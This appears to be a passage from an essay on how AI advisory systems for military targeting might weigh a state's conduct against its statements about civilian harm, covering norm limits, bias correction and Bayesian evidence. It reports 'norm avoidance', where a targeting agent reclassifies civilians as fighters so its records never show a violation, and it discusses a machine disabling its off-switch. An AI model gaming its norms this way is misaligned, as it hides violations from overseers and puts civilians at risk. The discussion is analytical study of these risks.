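Neither kind of evidence shows how much weight each should get, so someone has to choose. If developers don't, the model they use will still favour one kind. Ellis and Huang gave an AI agent a person's past lottery choices and that person's written instructions. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A defence ministry that switched from one model to the other could unknowingly change how much weight its stated principles get.

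### Norms as fixed limits

Under a weighted average, a large enough military gain can outweigh any principle. A designer can prevent this by treating norms as limits and using conduct only to choose among the options the norms allow. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a method that looks for the most useful course of action among those that satisfy a set of norms. A targeting system could rule out deliberate attacks on civilians, then use past decisions to rank the remaining strikes.

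*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) shows the difference in agents trained to play a survival game where killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. One agent lost points for each kill, which amounts to a weighted average. Another had a limit on its average number of kills across all games. A third lost nearly all credit for its score in any game where it killed more than one animal.

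| Design | Average score | Games with more than one kill |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each kill | 35.3 | 13.8% |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% |
| Limit in each game | 34.2 | 0.4% |

The scores were close, but the agent with the penalty broke the limit about 35 times as often as the agent with a limit in each game. The limit in each game is also the closest match to the proportionality rule, under which one excessive strike is a violation no matter how careful the other strikes that week were.

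Fixed limits also make decisions easier to explain. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) point out in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that an agent trained only on rewards can justify a decision only by saying that it maximised the reward. A system with explicit limits could tell a commander which limit ruled out a strike.

However, someone has to write the limits precisely enough for a machine to apply them. Singh and colleagues also tried a rule about proportionate force, under which killing a hostile creature more than five squares away was a violation. They acknowledge that this measures distance rather than threat, so an agent would break the rule by killing a distant archer who was shooting at it.

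The word "excessive" is even harder to turn into a rule. A designer could invent a number or let the system learn one from conduct. If it learned one, the system would use the fixed limits for clear cases, such as a deliberate attack on a market, and conduct for disputed cases, where a commander would most need advice.

A system may also learn to get around its limits. In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) designs an agent that learns by trial and error while software advisers argue about which norms apply. The thesis also describes "norm avoidance", in which an agent games its norms much as other agents game their rewards. For example, a targeting system forbidden to attack civilians might begin to classify more of the people near a target as fighters, so that its own records would never show it breaking the rule.

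### Correcting conduct for error

If conduct decides the disputed cases, the system needs to read it correctly. One approach is to give less weight to decisions that look like mistakes. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, did this with simulated human choices, three-quarters of which showed a known bias. A language model estimated how likely each choice was to be biased, and the system then weighted the choice by a formula equivalent to

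weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s(b − t)))

where b is the estimated probability of bias, t is a threshold and s controls how sharply the weight falls. With a threshold of 0.5 and an s of 10, a choice with a 10% probability of bias gets a weight of 0.98, and one with a 90% probability gets 0.02.

On the larger of the two test sets, a model trained on the unweighted choices was right 1.8% of the time. With the weights, it was right 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before any of this training. The improvement depended on how well the judging model recognised each bias. Performance rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, but hardly changed for four that it detected little better than chance.

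These questions had correct answers, but nobody has an established answer for how many civilian deaths destroying a radar station would justify. Identifying commanders' errors would therefore require normative assumptions. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a model determines what people really prefer. In war, such a model could also excuse too much, because treating every deadly strike as a mistake would make any army look humane.

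More observation does not always help. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that a person who misperceives results in one situation can behave exactly like a person who perceives them accurately in another. Suppose a commander's reports wrongly record half of all failed strikes as successes. If only 20% of strikes succeed, the reports will show a 60% success rate. This commander will make the same choices as one with accurate reports whose strikes succeed 60% of the time, provided both start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way. A system that sees only their choices cannot tell which commander has the faulty reports.

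Biechy and colleagues also show that an experiment can reveal some biases. An observer could make a person's favoured option fail repeatedly and see whether they give it up. Someone with confirmation bias, who discounts bad news about a trusted option, would keep choosing it. The same test cannot detect some fixed errors in perception. If a commander's reports missed some successes but never recorded a failure as a success, a run of failures would look the same to that commander as to a well-informed one. Armies could run such tests in exercises, but they would not make real strikes fail for this purpose.

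### How much a statement should count

States have incentives to say what others will approve of, just as commanders have incentives to approve or refuse strikes. A system can allow for this by estimating how likely different kinds of state would be to make the same statement.

The following example is invented. A system considers two hypotheses, that a state values foreign civilians little or that it values them highly, and starts by treating them as equally likely. It updates them with Bayes' rule:

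new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if "little" ÷ probability if "highly")

The state's strike record is four times as likely if it values civilians little as if it doesn't, so even odds that it values them little become 4 to 1, or 80%. The state then announces that it deeply regrets all civilian deaths, punishes its own officers for a careless strike, or does both.

| Evidence | Probability if "little" | Probability if "highly" | Resulting probability of "little" |
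|---|---|---|---|
| Strike record alone | Four times as likely | | 80% |
| Strike record and the announcement | 0.90 | 0.95 | 79% |
| Strike record and the punishment | 0.2 | 0.6 | 57% |
| All three | | | 56% |

The announcement is very weak evidence of how much the state cares about civilians, because a state that cares little would probably make it too. The punishment is much stronger evidence because it angers other officers and admits a failure, and a state that cares little about civilians would usually prefer to avoid both consequences.

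A statement can be as informative as conduct if its consequences for the state are as serious, as when a minister admits that a strike was unlawful and so exposes the government to lawsuits. Statements therefore count as evidence of concern for civilians to the extent that a state with little concern would be less willing to accept the consequences of making them.

The calculation can still go wrong if the system treats each announcement as independent evidence. Ten announcements would then lower the probability of "little" from 80% to 70%, and 40 would lower it to 32%. A press office could issue 40 in a few weeks. Repeating a statement adds almost no evidence, so the system should count the series as roughly one announcement.

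The probabilities are also someone's judgement. If an important ally were demanding the punishment, even a state that cared little might agree to it half the time. Raising that probability from 0.2 to 0.5 leaves the probability of "little" at 77% instead of 57%.

The hypotheses may also be wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that when two sources conflict because the system has misunderstood one of them, every candidate explanation fits at least one source badly. Bayes' rule still produces probabilities, but they may be meaningless. A state that values its allies' civilians highly and its enemies' civilians little fits neither hypothesis in the example, but the calculation would still divide all the probability between them.

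### Acts between speech and conduct

Punishing officers is one of several acts that are neither plain speech nor decisions to strike. Most of them come after the harm, and each has a cost. A state that cares little about civilians might have its own reasons for any of them:

| Act | What it can cost the state | Why a state that cares little might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating a strike | Staff time and the risk of finding fault | To quiet legislators or the press |
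| Prosecuting officers | Loyalty within the armed forces | To put the blame on a few juniors |
| Compensating victims | Money and an implied admission | To win local support or settle a lawsuit |
| Publishing errors | Evidence for critics and claimants | Because journalists have already found them |
| Cancelling a strike | The target | Because of bad weather or a better opportunity later |

*From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) reports that Britain has awarded £32 million in compensation in more than 6,600 cases of civilian harm in Iraq and Afghanistan, an average of less than £4,900 a case. Civilian harm can mean an injury as well as a death, so this average is not a price for a life.

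In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The United States later agreed to pay their families $61.8 million, or about $213,000 per victim if the money covered all 290.

The size of a payment may depend as much on the claimants' power as on the payer's values. Iran had taken the United States to the International Court of Justice, and the settlement came eight years after the attack. Most families in Iraq or Afghanistan had no government willing and able to do the same for them. A system that compared the two averages without accounting for this might infer that the United States values foreign civilians many times more than Britain does.

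A learning system should also consider why a payment was made. Under older American policy, officers could make condolence payments only to "friendly" civilians, with the stated aim of helping to fight terrorism and insurgency. A government that cared only about local cooperation would have paid too, so those payments are weak evidence of concern for the victims. Thompson and colleagues also report that the Pentagon often made few or no payments even where it admitted harm, although Congress had provided millions of dollars. Refusing to pay is stronger evidence of little concern for victims when the money is already available than when paying would be a real sacrifice, though officials may also have feared that a payment would look like an admission of guilt.

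Some responses come too late to reveal much about the original decision. In 2026 the Dutch defence ministry apologised and offered compensation to victims of an air strike on a university building in Mosul a decade earlier. This response is fairly strong evidence about the ministry's values in 2026, but weaker evidence about the values of those who approved the strike, who may have been different people.

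A state's promises to respond better belong on the list only once it starts to pay for them. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan with 11 objectives for preventing and responding to civilian harm, and it had begun hiring staff before the cuts of 2025. In May 2026 its inspector general reported that it had not fully achieved any of them. A system that gave the plan full credit in 2022 would have had to withdraw much of that credit later.

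### Acting while still uncertain

In the invented example, even the costly punishment leaves the system at 57%, not much better than a coin toss. One answer is for the system to stay uncertain and let people decide. In an assistance game, a machine helps a person without knowing the person's goal and learns about it along the way. *AssistanceZero* (2025) shows that this can work in a fairly complex setting, where an AI helps someone construct a building in the video game Minecraft without being told what it should look like. The method needs a model of how people respond to the AI's actions, so errors in that model can still mislead the AI about the person's goal.

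Uncertainty can also make a machine easier to control. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a machine dealing with a fully rational person will never disable its off-switch. When the person makes mistakes, the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

In war, the person who can switch the system off is usually a commander, whose values may be what the system is unsure about. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explains that the standard assistance game has one human and one machine, who share the same goals. The people living near the target are not players in this game, so deferring to the commander protects them only if the commander wants to protect them.

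Alternatively, the system could choose the more protective option when in doubt. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a stated objective as evidence of what its designers wanted in the situations they had in mind, and has the machine act cautiously in other situations. The negotiators who wrote the proportionality rule in the 1970s did not have in mind software that proposes hundreds of targets a day, so a system could reasonably be cautious about how far the rule applies to such software.

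Suppose that λ is 1 if the state values civilians little and 4 if it values them highly, and that a strike worth 10 points would kill four people. The strike is worth 6 points on the first hypothesis and −6 on the second. If the hypotheses have probabilities of 57% and 43%, the average is slightly above zero, so a system that used the average would recommend the strike. A more protective system would advise against it, because the second hypothesis is still quite likely and, if it is true, the deaths outweigh the gain.

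The designer has to decide which hypotheses to take seriously, and the evidence alone does not settle that. If the designer added a hypothesis with a λ of 1,000, a system that always guarded against the worst case would reject almost every strike expected to kill anyone, even a strike on a rocket crew firing at a town.

When the two kinds of evidence conflict, the system can sometimes delay choosing between them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested their methods in a simulated kitchen, including a case where one source favoured cake and the other favoured toast. Both start with dough, so the sensible course was to make the dough and then stop. In targeting, the equivalent might be to keep watching the building, request a newer photograph or prepare a smaller bomb. Striking rules out sparing the people nearby, but waiting works only while the target stays put and can mean losing it for good.

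Agreement between the sources can be more dangerous than disagreement, which at least signals that the system should be careful. If commanders and military manuals both ignored the patients who die when a power station stops supplying a hospital, the system would find no conflict, and nothing would prompt it to ask about those deaths.

### From a description to a standard

Suppose the state opens its archives and the probability that it places little value on civilians rises to 99%. The system could then predict the state's next strikes much better. But it would still have no reason to place little value on civilians in its own advice, because the calculation concerned only what the state values.

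A learning system that stays uncertain about human goals still faces the gap between "is" and "ought". *The Specification Trap*, a 2025 paper on fixed approaches to alignment, argues that this gap also affects the range of possible goals that an assistance game starts with. More evidence can show which of those goals people have, but not whether a machine should serve them.

Fixed limits come closer to being a standard, since designers choose them to constrain the system. But Kim and colleagues point out that the gap returns if a hybrid design learns its norms from experience.

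Using the description as a standard could also make the description harder to correct. An advisory system that inferred that the state places little value on civilians would recommend strikes on that basis, and commanders would carry out some of them. Those strikes would enter the record, and the next version of the system would treat them as further evidence of what the state values.
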